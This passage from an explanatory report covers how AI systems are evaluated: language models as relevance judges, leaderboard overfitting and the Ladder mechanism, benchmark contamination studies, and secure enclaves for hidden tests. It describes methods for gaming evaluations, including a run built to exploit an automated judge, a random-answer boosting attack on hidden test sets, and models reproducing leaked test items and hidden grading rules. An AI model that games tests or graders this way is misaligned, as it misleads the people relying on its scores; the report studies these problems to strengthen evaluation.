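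An assessor can mark a document as relevant or not, but a generated answer may be only partly right. The RAG evaluators therefore list "nuggets", the pieces of information that a good answer should contain, and mark some as vital. An answer's main score is the share of vital nuggets that it fully covers.

They also check whether the cited passages support the answer. A sentence earns 1 point for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. An answer with one fully supported sentence, one partly supported sentence and one sentence without a citation earns 1.5 points. Its precision is 0.75 (1.5 points divided by two citations), and its recall is 0.5 (1.5 points divided by three sentences).

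Human judging takes so much reading that in 2025 NIST's assessors covered only 22 of the 105 requests, and in the retrieval task they assessed documents from only three runs per group. Automated judges can cover every request and every run.

### Language models as relevance judges

Microsoft has used language models to help judge Bing's search results since late 2022. In early 2023 Faggioli and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rejudge an earlier TREC track, and the resulting ranking of systems had a rank correlation (tau) of 0.86 with the ranking from human judgments. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) still advised against replacing human judges with models, mainly because "LLMs are not people" and because a model might grade systems built on similar models.

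The 2024 RAG track was a larger test, with 77 runs from 19 teams. The organizers collected fresh queries from Bing's logs shortly before the deadline, so models were unlikely to have seen judgments for them in training. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, 2024) compared NIST's usual fully manual process with UMBRELA, an open-source tool that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to grade each passage from 0 to 3. The study also tested two mixtures of the methods. In both, UMBRELA discarded passages it graded 0 and human assessors judged the rest, but in only one could the assessors see UMBRELA's grades.

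UMBRELA was more lenient than the assessors. In an average pool of 332 passages, the assessors graded 172 as having nothing to do with the query, and UMBRELA graded only 108 that way. But the system rankings based on UMBRELA's judgments and on manual judgments had a tau of 0.89. Removing passages in advance cut the assessors' pools by about 40 percent, but neither mixture of human and UMBRELA judgments matched the manual ranking better than UMBRELA did alone. Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that UMBRELA could replace manual judgments for ranking systems.

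Agreement on individual documents is much weaker. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026) reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.42 to 0.50 between UMBRELA and the assessors of five earlier TREC tracks. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. As with Voorhees's human assessors, many disagreements about individual documents can leave the ranking of systems mostly intact. Whether the ranking holds also depends on the metric. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) reviews work on Brazilian Portuguese collections in which model judgments preserved the ranking on some common metrics but not on precision or recall over the top ten documents.

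Soboroff, writing for himself and not for NIST, argues that no amount of agreement with human judges would show that a model can replace them. A search system predicts which documents are relevant, and so does a judge. If a model were the better predictor, developers would build it into the search system. An answer key also limits the performance a test can measure, because a system gets a perfect score only by matching the key. If a new system finds a relevant document that the judging model wrongly rejected, the system loses points. Better models could therefore score worse than the older model that produced the key.

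Soboroff admits that human judgments also limit the performance an evaluation can measure, but he considers human performance the right ideal for a search system. He would accept a model as judge if it knew more than the systems under test, for example because it had trained on human judgments for the same topics. He also suggests that a model could check assessors' work for mistakes.

Soboroff's ceiling argument supports a weaker claim than the title of his article implies. No system can score higher than the answer key, but a flawed key can still rank two imperfect systems correctly, as Voorhees's experiment showed. The ranking becomes unreliable when the key's errors favor some systems over others. Soboroff also coauthored the 2024 study that recommended UMBRELA. It cites his objections and includes a promise to "let empirical analyses have the last word".

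In *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, Clarke and Dietz (2024) looked for such favoritism in the same data. The overall tau of 0.89 was partly due to weak systems that any judge could tell apart from strong ones. Among the top 20 systems, tau fell to 0.51, so human and automated judgments ordered about 24 percent of pairs differently. Clarke's team had also entered a run designed to exploit an automated judge. The team pooled the top documents from 15 preliminary runs and had GPT-4o grade and order them. This run ranked 5th under UMBRELA's judgments and 28th under human judgments.

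They then simulated what would happen if every participant used the judge, by reordering each run according to UMBRELA's grades. The reordered runs consistently did better under human judgments too, so a developer would have a legitimate reason to reorder results this way. But the automated evaluation became nearly useless for ranking the best systems. Tau fell to 0.44 among the best 20 systems and to −0.40 among the best five, where seven of the ten pairs were in the wrong order. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 with UMBRELA as judge but only 0.68 to 0.72 with human judges. This is a worst case, because the same grades were used for both reordering and scoring. A stronger model would not remove the problem, since participants could use it as well.

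For 2025 the organizers replaced the single judge with a group of models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3. Upadhyay and colleagues again found that the models agreed strongly with human assessors on the overall ranking of runs and less on individual requests. In their published scores for the retrieval task, the same ten runs lead under both kinds of judge, but the judges order 11 of the 45 pairs (24 percent) differently, a rate similar to 2024's. Six of those 11 pairs are among four runs whose human-judged scores all lie between 0.644 and 0.646, and 22 requests are too few to say which of the four is best. Some of the disagreement that Clarke and Dietz found may also have been between near-ties, since their comparison used only 27 queries and had no error bars.

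Human and model judges differed more clearly when grading generated answers. For 20 runs, NIST's assessors and GPT-4.1 each decided which nuggets the answers contained, working from the same list. GPT-4.1 scored all 20 runs higher than the assessors did, raising the best run from 0.39 to 0.48 and another from 0.18 to 0.30. When models also wrote the list of nuggets, the run that human assessors had ranked first fell to fifth. Model judges can therefore separate strong systems from weak ones, but showing that a system beats the best existing one still requires human judgments.

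But those human judgments are no longer entirely independent of language models. An automated process wrote the 2025 requests from clusters of related queries. GPT-4.1 then helped break each request into subtopics, which people reviewed and edited where necessary. NIST's assessors graded each document by how many of those subtopics it covered, and the model judges used the same list.

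## What hidden test data protect against

NIST's secret face photographs and TREC's late-written answer keys both prevent contamination. Hidden data also help against gradual overfitting, where a developer who submits many versions and keeps every change that raises the score can end up with a system tuned to those particular items without having seen any of them. Because the evaluator of a hidden test decides how many scores to give out and how much each one reveals, developers can't score themselves thousands of times in private, as they can with a public test.

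### How repeated scoring wears out a test

Suppose a system would correctly answer 70 percent of all questions of a certain kind. That is its true accuracy. On 500 questions drawn at random, luck might give it 67 or 72 percent. According to Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, the chance that the score on n independent items misses the true accuracy by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2ε²n). For k systems, the chance that at least one score is that far off is at most k times as large. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, start from this bound. Setting it equal to a small probability δ and solving for ε gives:

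ε = √( ln(2k/δ) ÷ 2n )

With probability at least 1 − δ, all k scores are within ε of the true accuracies. For 100 systems and δ = 0.05, ln(4,000) is about 8.3, so ε is about 9 percentage points with 500 items and 2 points with 10,000. Adding systems increases ε only slightly, because ε depends on k through a logarithm. With 10,000 items, going from 100 systems to 10,000 raises ε from about 2 points to 2.5.

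The formula assumes that the developers fixed all k systems before anyone saw a score. Blum and Hardt describe an attack that shows what can happen otherwise. Take a hidden test of 4,000 yes-or-no questions:

1. Submit 500 answer sheets filled in at random.
2. Keep the sheets that score above 50 percent, which will be about half of them.
3. Answer each question the way most of the kept sheets do, and submit the result.

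Each kept sheet is right about 50.6 percent of the time, and the vote combines these small advantages. By a rough calculation, the final sheet scores about 58 percent, although it would get 50 percent on other questions. For 500 systems fixed in advance, the formula allows a gap of only 3.5 points. The attack's gap also grows much faster as submissions increase, because it grows with √(k/n), so four times as many sheets roughly double it.

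No serious developer submits random guesses, but anyone who picks changes by their test score is doing a milder version of the same thing.

### Submission limits, coarse feedback and the Ladder

The formula can be rescued by letting k count every system that a developer might have submitted, depending on the scores it got. Suppose a developer has a fixed method for turning feedback into the next version and makes 20 submissions to a test of 10,000 items. With δ = 0.05, the formula gives:

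| Feedback after each submission | Systems that could arise | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| None until the end | 20 | 1.8 points |
| "Better" or "not better" | About 1 million | 3.0 points |
| Score to a tenth of a point | About 10⁵⁷ | 8.2 points |

Submission limits, such as the four-month interval in FRTE, reduce the number of steps, and coarse feedback reduces the possible outcomes at each step. Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning competitions, used both when Blum and Hardt wrote. But it rounded scores to five decimal places, which is far too fine to help, because the attack still works with rounding errors of up to about 1/√n, or 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 items.

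Under Blum and Hardt's Ladder mechanism, the evaluator publishes a new score only if it beats the developer's previous best by a set margin, and rounds it to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise the developer sees its old best score again. With a margin of one point, a score can improve at most about 100 times, no matter how many versions the developer submits. Nearly all submissions therefore return the same uninformative answer, which keeps the number of possible systems manageable. In the worst case, the error grows in proportion to (log k ÷ n)^(1/3). This is much slower growth in k than √k, but the cube root means that additional test items help less than they do for systems fixed in advance. The developer also gets no credit for improvements smaller than the margin.

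When Blum and Hardt reran 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle competition on photo quality, the Ladder's rankings were nearly the same as Kaggle's because teams had done little tuning to the test. Blum and Hardt suggest that teams often use a score only to check whether a new version beats their best one, which has much the same effect as using the Ladder.

Later evidence fits that explanation. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) cites a study of more than 100 Kaggle competitions that found little overfitting when it compared the rankings teams saw during the contest with final rankings on separate data. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) notes that when researchers rebuilt image recognition tests with new pictures, accuracy changed but models' relative progress mostly stayed the same. The worst case is therefore rare when people make the submissions.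 But AI agents that revise their own code can submit far more often than people, and *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) proposes telling them only whether a revision passed.

The Ladder has two weaknesses that matter to an evaluator of general-purpose models. First, the number of test items it needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant controls, according to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015). Second, each record score reveals something about the hidden test data, and *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* points out that when a test has many separate rankings, say for mathematics, coding and translation, many more submissions set a record in at least one of them.

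Small hidden sets are the most vulnerable to repeated scoring. ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract puzzles, had 100 tasks in its private set. According to *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), the organizers used the same 100 tasks in four competitions and reported about 10,000 scores on them. Even for 10,000 systems fixed in advance, the formula guarantees only that scores are within 25 points of their true values. For ARC-AGI-2, the organizers made two hidden sets of 120 tasks, one for the live leaderboard and one for the final ranking, according to *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026). *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the 2025 contest drew 15,154 entries from 1,455 teams. A team that tuned its entry to quirks of the leaderboard set would have gained nothing from that tuning in the final ranking.

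### How much contamination inflates scores

Test items get into a language model's training data through web pages that quote them, public datasets that include them, and artificial data built from them. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) reports that one large web corpus contained 27.7 percent of the items in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test. Developers can search for such overlaps and delete them. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a filter that looks for matching runs of eight tokens (words or parts of words) and states that the filter misses paraphrased or translated items.

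An overlap does not show how much a score has risen, but researchers can estimate this by writing new items to match a public test and comparing a model's scores on the two. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) did this for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that OpenAI published in 2021. Annotators at Scale AI wrote 2,108 new problems without help from a language model. Other annotators solved each problem without seeing the answer, and the team discarded any on which they disagreed. The team then made further checks and matched the size of the answers to GSM8K's, which left 1,205 problems.

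The comparison depends on the new test being no harder than the old one. When 19 annotators tried to pick the new problem out of a group of five, they succeeded 21.8 percent of the time, barely better than chance. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems and 4.1 old ones.

Some models scored up to 8 percent lower on the new problems. The Phi and Mistral families dropped at almost every size, while the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models dropped little or not at all. Either their developers had been more careful to keep test problems out of the training data, or the models were good enough not to need the leaked answers. Zhang and colleagues lean toward the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and a company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for just one of its models. The weaker models could also still reason through new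 problems. Phi-2 scored 6 percent lower on them but solved more than half.

Several later studies also found little inflation. *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?* (2025) rebuilt a logic test with new names and concepts. Scores fell for Falcon3 10B, but not for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Phi-4 or Gemma 3. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, ranked 47 public models, mostly from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 era, on original and paraphrased items. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. With newly written items in place of the paraphrases, the correlation was 0.972. To check that their method could detect contamination, they also tested models that others had deliberately trained on the test items. Those models gained about 19 points.

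In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) found that five open-weight models scored no measurably better on the public wording of GSM8K and a set of science questions than on paraphrases. They then tested their method by leaking GSM8K items to four models during training. The leak raised accuracy by 25 points on the leaked wording and by 19 points on paraphrases, so comparing the two would have revealed only about 6 of the 25 points. Paraphrase studies that find no gap are therefore weak evidence that a model has not trained on the test items, and studies that use new problems deserve more weight.

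The newest evidence is much worse for some developers. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined four Chinese base models, meaning models before their developers train them to follow instructions. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing. If the model went on to reproduce another test item in full, with its answer, they counted that item as leaked. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from Baidu, reproduced 96 percent of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, in one case including the typo "examble". The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks with no credit for leaked items:

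| Base model | HumanEval items leaked | Original average | Average without credit for leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.2 | 68.6 |

After the adjustment, ERNIE falls from first place to last. The adjustment is harsh, because the model could presumably have solved some of the leaked problems anyway. But the test for leaks counted only exact matches, so it missed anything the model had learned in different wording. How much the leaks inflated ERNIE's score is uncertain, but its lead over the other three models is not credible.

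Finished models show signs of the same problem. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reran a comparison in which other researchers had altered the requirements or starting code of 89 familiar programming tasks. On the altered versions, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score fell from 75.8 to 62.5 percent and Kimi-K3.1-Pro's from 83.8 to 68.0. The alterations may have made some tasks harder, so contamination may not explain the whole drop. A second experiment provides stronger evidence. Asked to list its instructions for harmonizing a melody in the style of Bach, Kimi-K3.1-Pro gave the four vocal ranges that the grading program checks, though the task mentioned none. A musician might have guessed those ranges, but the model listed unstated grading rules on 34 of 66 tasks, compared with only 6 for its predecessor.

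Xiao and Cheng's reassuring result about rankings depended on contamination being similar across models. Contamination varies widely among these recent models, and hidden data are most valuable when it does.

### What secrecy costs

Outsiders have found many mistakes in public tests. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) lists audits that uncovered wrong answers in MMLU and faulty grading in SWE-bench, a test of software repair. OpenAI stopped using a later version of SWE-bench partly because of flawed grading, according to its *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026).

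Scoring software can be wrong too. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) describes errors in HAL, a public leaderboard for AI agents. In one case, regrading cut a score from 0.99 to 0.17. Outsiders could trace the errors because HAL's code and records were open. The maintainers fixed the code quickly, but the published scores stayed wrong.

Open test data make such checks possible, but the checks can still take a lot of work. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) reports that seven annotators spent about two years reviewing the labels in a collection of scanned documents. They found wrong or doubtful labels on 11.8 percent of the test pages. An automated method estimated an error rate of only 2 to 6 percent, because it relied on a model that had learned from the same bad labels.

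Only the evaluator can find and fix flaws in a hidden test, and evaluators have other work to do. ARC-AGI-1's private set stayed the same from 2019 to 2024 despite known flaws. In 2020, no single entry had solved more than 20 percent of its tasks, but 49 percent were each solved by at least one team's brute-force search, so about half the set was a poor measure of abstract reasoning.

Secrecy also leaves some problems unsolved. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) points out that developers can still try many versions privately and disclose only the favorable results. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 benchmarks and found that private ones stopped separating the best models about as quickly as public ones, but only four of the 60 were private, so the evidence is weak. They also found that larger tests keep separating the best models for longer. This result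 follows partly from their index, which treats a given gap between models as more meaningful when the test has more items. Still, the formula for repeated scoring gives an independent reason to prefer large tests.

### Letting outsiders check a hidden test

The simplest remedy is to publish a sample of the test items. Zhang and colleagues released 50 of their problems, and *M-GATE* (2026), a translation and grammar benchmark, publishes examples that are not in the live test. A sample lets outsiders judge the items' style and difficulty, but it cannot reveal errors in the items that stay hidden.

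Some evaluators keep a full public test set alongside the private one. If the two are equally hard, a lower score on the private set is a warning sign of tuning or contamination. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), scores on the ARC puzzles fall by 10 to 20 percent from public to private sets, and only 13 of 66 papers report both. But *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) notes that the public set of the first version was generally easier, so some of that drop comes from the difference in difficulty.

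Evaluators can also promise to publish a hidden set when they retire it. Zhang and colleagues committed to releasing theirs once three open models of different lineages had scored 95 percent on it, or in June 2025 if that came first. Outsiders could then check the old results, and the fixed date kept the team from postponing this indefinitely. The team also held back a few further problems to check for leaks, since testing closed models meant sending the main set through the developers' own services.

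While a test is still in use, an evaluator could let outside auditors read the items under a confidentiality agreement. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) calls for every leaderboard to publish an audit trail with the results of audits, any unstated requirements in the grading, checks for leaks, and a second score on a cleaner subset. An evaluator could publish most of that without exposing the items.

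*LLM Olympiad* argues for a "sealed exam", in which evaluators use each set of test items once and then publish it. Developers cannot tune their models to the items beforehand, and outsiders can check every answer afterwards. TREC has worked much like this since 1992, although anyone who builds a system after publication can train on the answers. Evaluators also have to pay for a new exam each time.

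## Why closed language models cannot be tested as submitted software

In FRTE, the developer submits its software to NIST, which runs it on hidden test items such as pairs of passport photographs. The photographs never leave NIST's computers, and the developer learns only the software's error rates.

Suppose the item is a chemistry question and the system is a closed language model. The evaluator's script sends the question over the internet to the developer's service. Encryption protects it in transit, but the developer's server must decrypt it before the model can process it, and after that the developer controls the text. The server may log it. An employee may read the log while investigating a fault, and another may add the log to the next training set without realizing that it contains a test.

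The evaluator keeps the answer key, which limits the damage from a leaked question. But the question is still useful to a developer, whose staff or next model can often work out the answer.

An evaluator can also run new tests on a closed model only while the developer still offers it. By contrast, Grother and colleagues explained in 2019 that if NIST obtained a new collection of passport photographs, it would run each developer's two latest algorithms on it without the developers having to do anything.

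### Why developers keep the weights

Submitting a language model for testing, as face recognition vendors submit their libraries, would mean handing over its weights. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains why developers don't do this. The weights took an enormous investment to produce, they are trade secrets, and the model may have capabilities that are dangerous if misused. Anyone who copies the file gets the model without paying for the training, and the developer cannot take it back. The software that runs the model is often secret too.

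Many of these researchers work at Google, which has an interest in the matter, but others work for organizations that test models. The researchers know of no outside evaluator who has ever received an unprotected copy of a frontier model's weights to keep a benchmark secret. Some evaluators get access to weights for other purposes, such as studying a model's internal activity, but they tend to be people with close ties to the developer, including its own employees.

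Hardware is a smaller obstacle. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes, so the weights alone would need 13 of NVIDIA's 80-gigabyte H100 processors. A government can rent these, so unlike the other two obstacles, this one could be solved with money.

### A service can change during the test

Software submitted to FRTE stays the same throughout the test, but a language model service may change. The developer can alter the model, the filters around it or the hidden instructions that precede each prompt. The service's answers also vary randomly, even without such changes.

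The filters on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, could determine whether a test prompt was answered and by which model. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, Anthropic screened each prompt for topics such as cybersecurity and biology before it reached the model. Through the API, a flagged prompt produced a refusal unless the evaluator chose to have an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer instead. In Anthropic's own applications, the switch to Opus 4.8 was automatic. The company's coding tool recorded the switch only in a separate log, which testers had to search to find out which model they had tested.

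The testing company Vals AI published scores under two rules:

| Test | Opus 4.8 retries refused prompts | Refusals count as failures |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.18% | 55.56% |
| Vals Index (overall) | 75.14% | 74.92% |

On the science questions, the choice of rule moved Fable 5 from 2nd place to 94th. Neither score measures Fable 5's own ability in science, because the first includes another model's answers and the second mostly reflects how often the filter intervened. Both scores also depend on a filter that Anthropic could adjust at any time. Anthropic later temporarily withdrew the model, and during that time outsiders could not repeat their tests at all.

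Features of the service can change a score just as much. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles whose rules a model has to discover as it plays. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent in the official setup, which discarded the model's reasoning after each action. The Decoder reports that OpenAI then ran the model through its own newer interface, which keeps the reasoning and summarizes old material, and claimed a better result than Anthropic's Opus 5, which had scored about 30 percent. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the puzzles, now reports results with and without such features separately. This is sensible, but the tester still depends on the developer's description of its interface.

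Developers sometimes announce a change by altering the model's name. ARC Prize lists DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 72.9 percent on ARC-AGI-2 in September 2026, and a version with "1017" added to its name at 78.1 percent in October. If DeepSeek had kept the same name, testers could have discovered the update only by noticing different answers.

Overloaded services also cause gaps in test results. ARC Prize sometimes omits a model's result at a given reasoning level because requests time out and repeated attempts fail. This happens more often at higher levels, where models usually perform best.

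### Promising not to keep the questions

The cheapest protection is a "zero data retention" agreement, in which the developer promises not to store prompts or answers after processing them. The evaluator pays little more than the normal price of the service and needs no special equipment.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promises eligible API customers zero data retention and says that employees cannot review their content. OpenAI does not train on enterprise data unless the customer agrees. An exception covers images that may show child sexual abuse, which the law requires OpenAI to report. OpenAI warns that some features may still store data, and it reserves the right to make particular models ineligible.

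Anthropic's June 2026 terms for Fable 5 required the company to keep prompts and answers for at least 30 days, and longer for safety investigations or legal reasons. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that serious misuse may be spread over many sessions and accounts, so a system that discards each exchange immediately would miss it. This is a reasonable argument for monitoring customers, but the policy also meant that Anthropic would keep the questions from any secret test, and ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on the model.

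In September, Anthropic changed its approach and announced a system that lets customers keep the stored data in their own cloud accounts, with automated monitoring and no review by Anthropic's staff. In the meantime, eligible customers could use Fable 5 with zero retention. ARC Prize's table now includes an ARC-AGI-2 score of 89.2 percent for the model, so the two organizations evidently reached some arrangement.

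OpenAI is developing a similar system that will report the type and seriousness of suspected misuse to the company without showing staff the text. Testers of dangerous capabilities may trigger it regularly, because hundreds of questions about poisons from one account look much like preparation for a crime.

The evaluator has to take all these promises on trust because it cannot check whether the developer deleted anything. A contract lets an evaluator seek compensation for a leak, but only if it can detect one. The experiments with leaked arithmetic problems showed that comparing a model's scores on original and paraphrased questions can miss most of the effect of a leak. Trask and colleagues also point out that a well-meaning company could leak test items by accident.

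### ARC-AGI-2 and the semi-private set

ARC Prize deals with this risk by assuming some leakage. ARC-AGI-2 has two hidden sets: a "private" set for the annual Kaggle competition, where entrants submit software that runs without internet access, and a "semi-private" set for commercial models. *ARC Prize 2025* acknowledges that the semi-private puzzles "have been exposed to commercial APIs and thus carry some risk of leakage".

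In 2025, the best competition entry solved 24 percent of the private set, while the best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified solved 37.6 percent of the semi-private set. Because of the division, the stronger system was tested on the less secure set.

ARC Prize requires a zero-retention agreement from every company whose model it tests this way, and it turns off web search so that the model can't send a puzzle to a search engine. It releases a new version of the test roughly once a year, before the old one has been exposed too much. Its main leaderboard accepts only commercial services with revenue above $10 million a month, on the theory that paying customers discourage a company from tuning a model to benchmarks. The revenue requirement may well discourage such tuning, but it doesn't affect whether the company deletes its logs, and it excludes smaller developers.

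ARC Prize also compares scores on the semi-private puzzles with scores on public ones. If the gap narrows over time, the hidden puzzles may have leaked. But ARC Prize also treats a small gap as a good sign, and verifies an outside entry on ARC-AGI-2 only if the two scores are within three percentage points of each other. A small gap can therefore mean that neither set has leaked or that both have.

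The comparison is even less informative as scores approach 100 percent. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had reached 95.8 percent on the semi-private set, so its public score could be at most 4.2 points higher. The rise from 37.6 percent in less than a year is probably mostly real, since models from several companies improved together and also did well on the newer ARC-AGI-3. But the scores alone are not enough to rule out some help from leaked puzzles.

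Small differences between the leading models' scores are not very meaningful. ARC Prize limits each test to $10,000 and uses a single run. Each of the 120 puzzles counts for about 0.8 points, and the best November entries from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were only two points apart.

Keeping a test's puzzles secret also doesn't hide what kind of puzzles they are. A developer who has seen the public examples can generate thousands of similar puzzles and train on them without breaking any agreement. The Decoder describes a possible case, in which Opus 5 improved greatly on ARC-AGI-3 but much less on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games. Guanghan Ning, who made Witness, thinks the pattern fits training on games similar to those in ARC-AGI-3, though the results cannot show what Anthropic trained on. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that the results do not rule out a broader improvement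 in reasoning.

Other evaluators who use the semi-private set face the same uncertainty about it. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* calls the set "held-out and uncontaminated", but then defines "semi-private" as meaning that other parties may have seen the tasks, so the first description may be wrong.

### Watching the developer, or moving the model

A developer could also run the test on its own machines while the evaluator's staff watch. The staff could check which version of the model was loaded, record the settings and make sure ordinary logging was off. This would require some travel and several people's time. It would also help guard against the risk, described by Trask and colleagues, that whoever runs a computer secretly substitutes a different program and returns false results.

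Observers see only what appears on a screen and rely on the company's engineers to explain it, so they cannot tell whether another process is copying the questions from the computer's memory. The safest approach is a sealed exam with new questions for every session.

Alternatively, the developer could deliver the weights to a secure government laboratory or a third party that both sides accept. This comes closest to the FRTE arrangement. It keeps the questions safe, but the developer now has to trust the laboratory's network, guards and staff with its most valuable asset. The laboratory needs suitable processors, strong security and engineers who can install an unfamiliar model correctly.

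The laboratory would also have to confirm that it had received the right model. NIST's check for identical outputs would not work on a language model whose answers vary. The laboratory could only compare average scores on some public questions, which would reveal a serious fault but perhaps not a small one. It would also be testing the model alone, unless the developer delivered the filters and other software that customers encounter.

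The rules for such access are still at an early stage. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on consultations with 39 experts, some from frontier developers. An evaluator can have early access of the kind NIST has arranged for CAISI without holding the model's weights.

### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts, so that even the owner of the machine cannot read it. In principle, a developer and an evaluator can both put their secrets into an enclave and take out only the score. Trask and colleagues describe a procedure that works roughly as follows:

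1. One side rents a machine with an enclave and starts the agreed software on it.
2. The chip computes a hash of that software, a short number that changes if anyone alters the code. It signs the hash with a key derived from secrets that the manufacturer built into the chip.
3. Both sides check the signature and compare the hash with the one they expect.
4. The developer uploads the weights and the code that runs the model, and the evaluator uploads the questions and the scoring code. Each side has to approve the other's code. Either can hide parts of its own code if a program confirms that those parts call only approved functions, none of which can send data out.
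5. The enclave runs the test, releases the result and shuts down.

The nonprofit OpenMined, which develops the open-source software PySyft for computing on private data, has helped run two pilots. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes the first, which used public material in place of real secrets. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) announced the second, in which the nonprofit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) and Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested a proprietary Google model with questions that Google was not supposed to see. AVERI used questions from the benchmark consortium MLCommons.

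| | 2024 pilot | 2026 pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
| Evaluator | UK AISI | AVERI; Singapore's AI Safety Institute |
| Model | GPT-2, as a stand-in | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
| Test items | Five rows of a public biology dataset | Unreleased prompts about harmful content |
| Cloud provider | Microsoft | Google |
| Total time | 28 minutes 3 seconds | Not reported |
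| Time for data transfer and computing | 1 minute 11 seconds | Not reported |
| Slowdown from the enclave | Under 5 percent, cited | Under 5 percent, cited from NVIDIA |

The pilots did not measure the 5 percent figure. The only measured overhead is the time the 2024 test took, and human work took up nearly all of it. Even with everyone on the same call, agreeing on a test of five items took almost 27 minutes. Trask and colleagues report that legal agreements and code review were still the main bottleneck in 2026.

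An enclave replaces trust in the developer with trust that the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer will not conspire. In the 2026 pilot, however, Google was both the developer and the cloud provider, and it also ran the service that signed and checked the report on the enclave's software. AVERI knowingly accepted that it could not inspect all of Gemini's code or confirm that the code called only approved functions, because some of it relied on proprietary components that the team could not replace.

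Isaac and colleagues' statement that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts" is therefore too strong. The pilot made an accidental leak much less likely, because no ordinary log would have contained the questions, but it offered weaker protection against a company determined to cheat. Using an independent cloud provider would partly fix this, though a developer might then worry more about the security of its weights.

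Enclaves can have faults of their own. Meta uses them to process WhatsApp messages with AI without being able to read the messages. The security company Trail of Bits audited that system and found 28 problems, eight of them serious enough to let attackers bypass the privacy protections. Its report, *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), also describes the fixes. Evaluators' first systems will probably need similar repairs.

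Size is also a problem, because the largest models need many processors with encrypted connections between them, whereas Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ran on a single H100. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warn that the timing of messages between processors could reveal proprietary details of a model. An enclave also does not prove that the weights inside it are the ones that serve paying customers, though the evaluator could look for differences by sending some public questions to both the enclave and the commercial service.

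Homomorphic encryption would remove the need to trust the chip, because it lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. However, each calculation requires far more computing power, and neither pilot used this method.

In March 2026, CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined to study evaluations in which the data, model or benchmark must stay confidential. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) says the work will use PySyft and inform voluntary standards and best practices. CAISI has not committed to testing any particular closed model this way.

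### Open-weight models can still be tested the old way

None of these arrangements is necessary for an open-weight model. The evaluator can run it without sending the developer any questions, as CAISI did with DeepSeek V4. The evaluator does not need the developer's permission, and the developer cannot change the model during the test or withdraw it afterwards. Trask and colleagues call running a model this way "trivial", which overlooks the cost of the processors and the risk of a faulty installation. An evaluator that rents the machines also has to trust the cloud provider with the questions, though the provider usually has less reason than the developer to want them.

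The advantage mostly disappears when an evaluator compares open-weight and closed models. A fair comparison requires giving both the same questions, and the first ordinary API request to a closed model puts those questions on its developer's servers. This affects ARC Prize and CAISI, and it would affect AITE if NIST graded both kinds of model on the same hidden data. The evaluator can still run the open-weight models first, while the questions are secret. After that, the questions stay secret only if every company that has received them protects them.

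## NIST's attempts to extend its methods to large models

Since 2024, NIST has started three programs that test large models. AITE gives models hidden images to interpret. NIST GenAI sets systems that write text against systems that try to detect machine-written text. ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI) has people hold conversations with chatbots. Each program borrows from the face or search tests.

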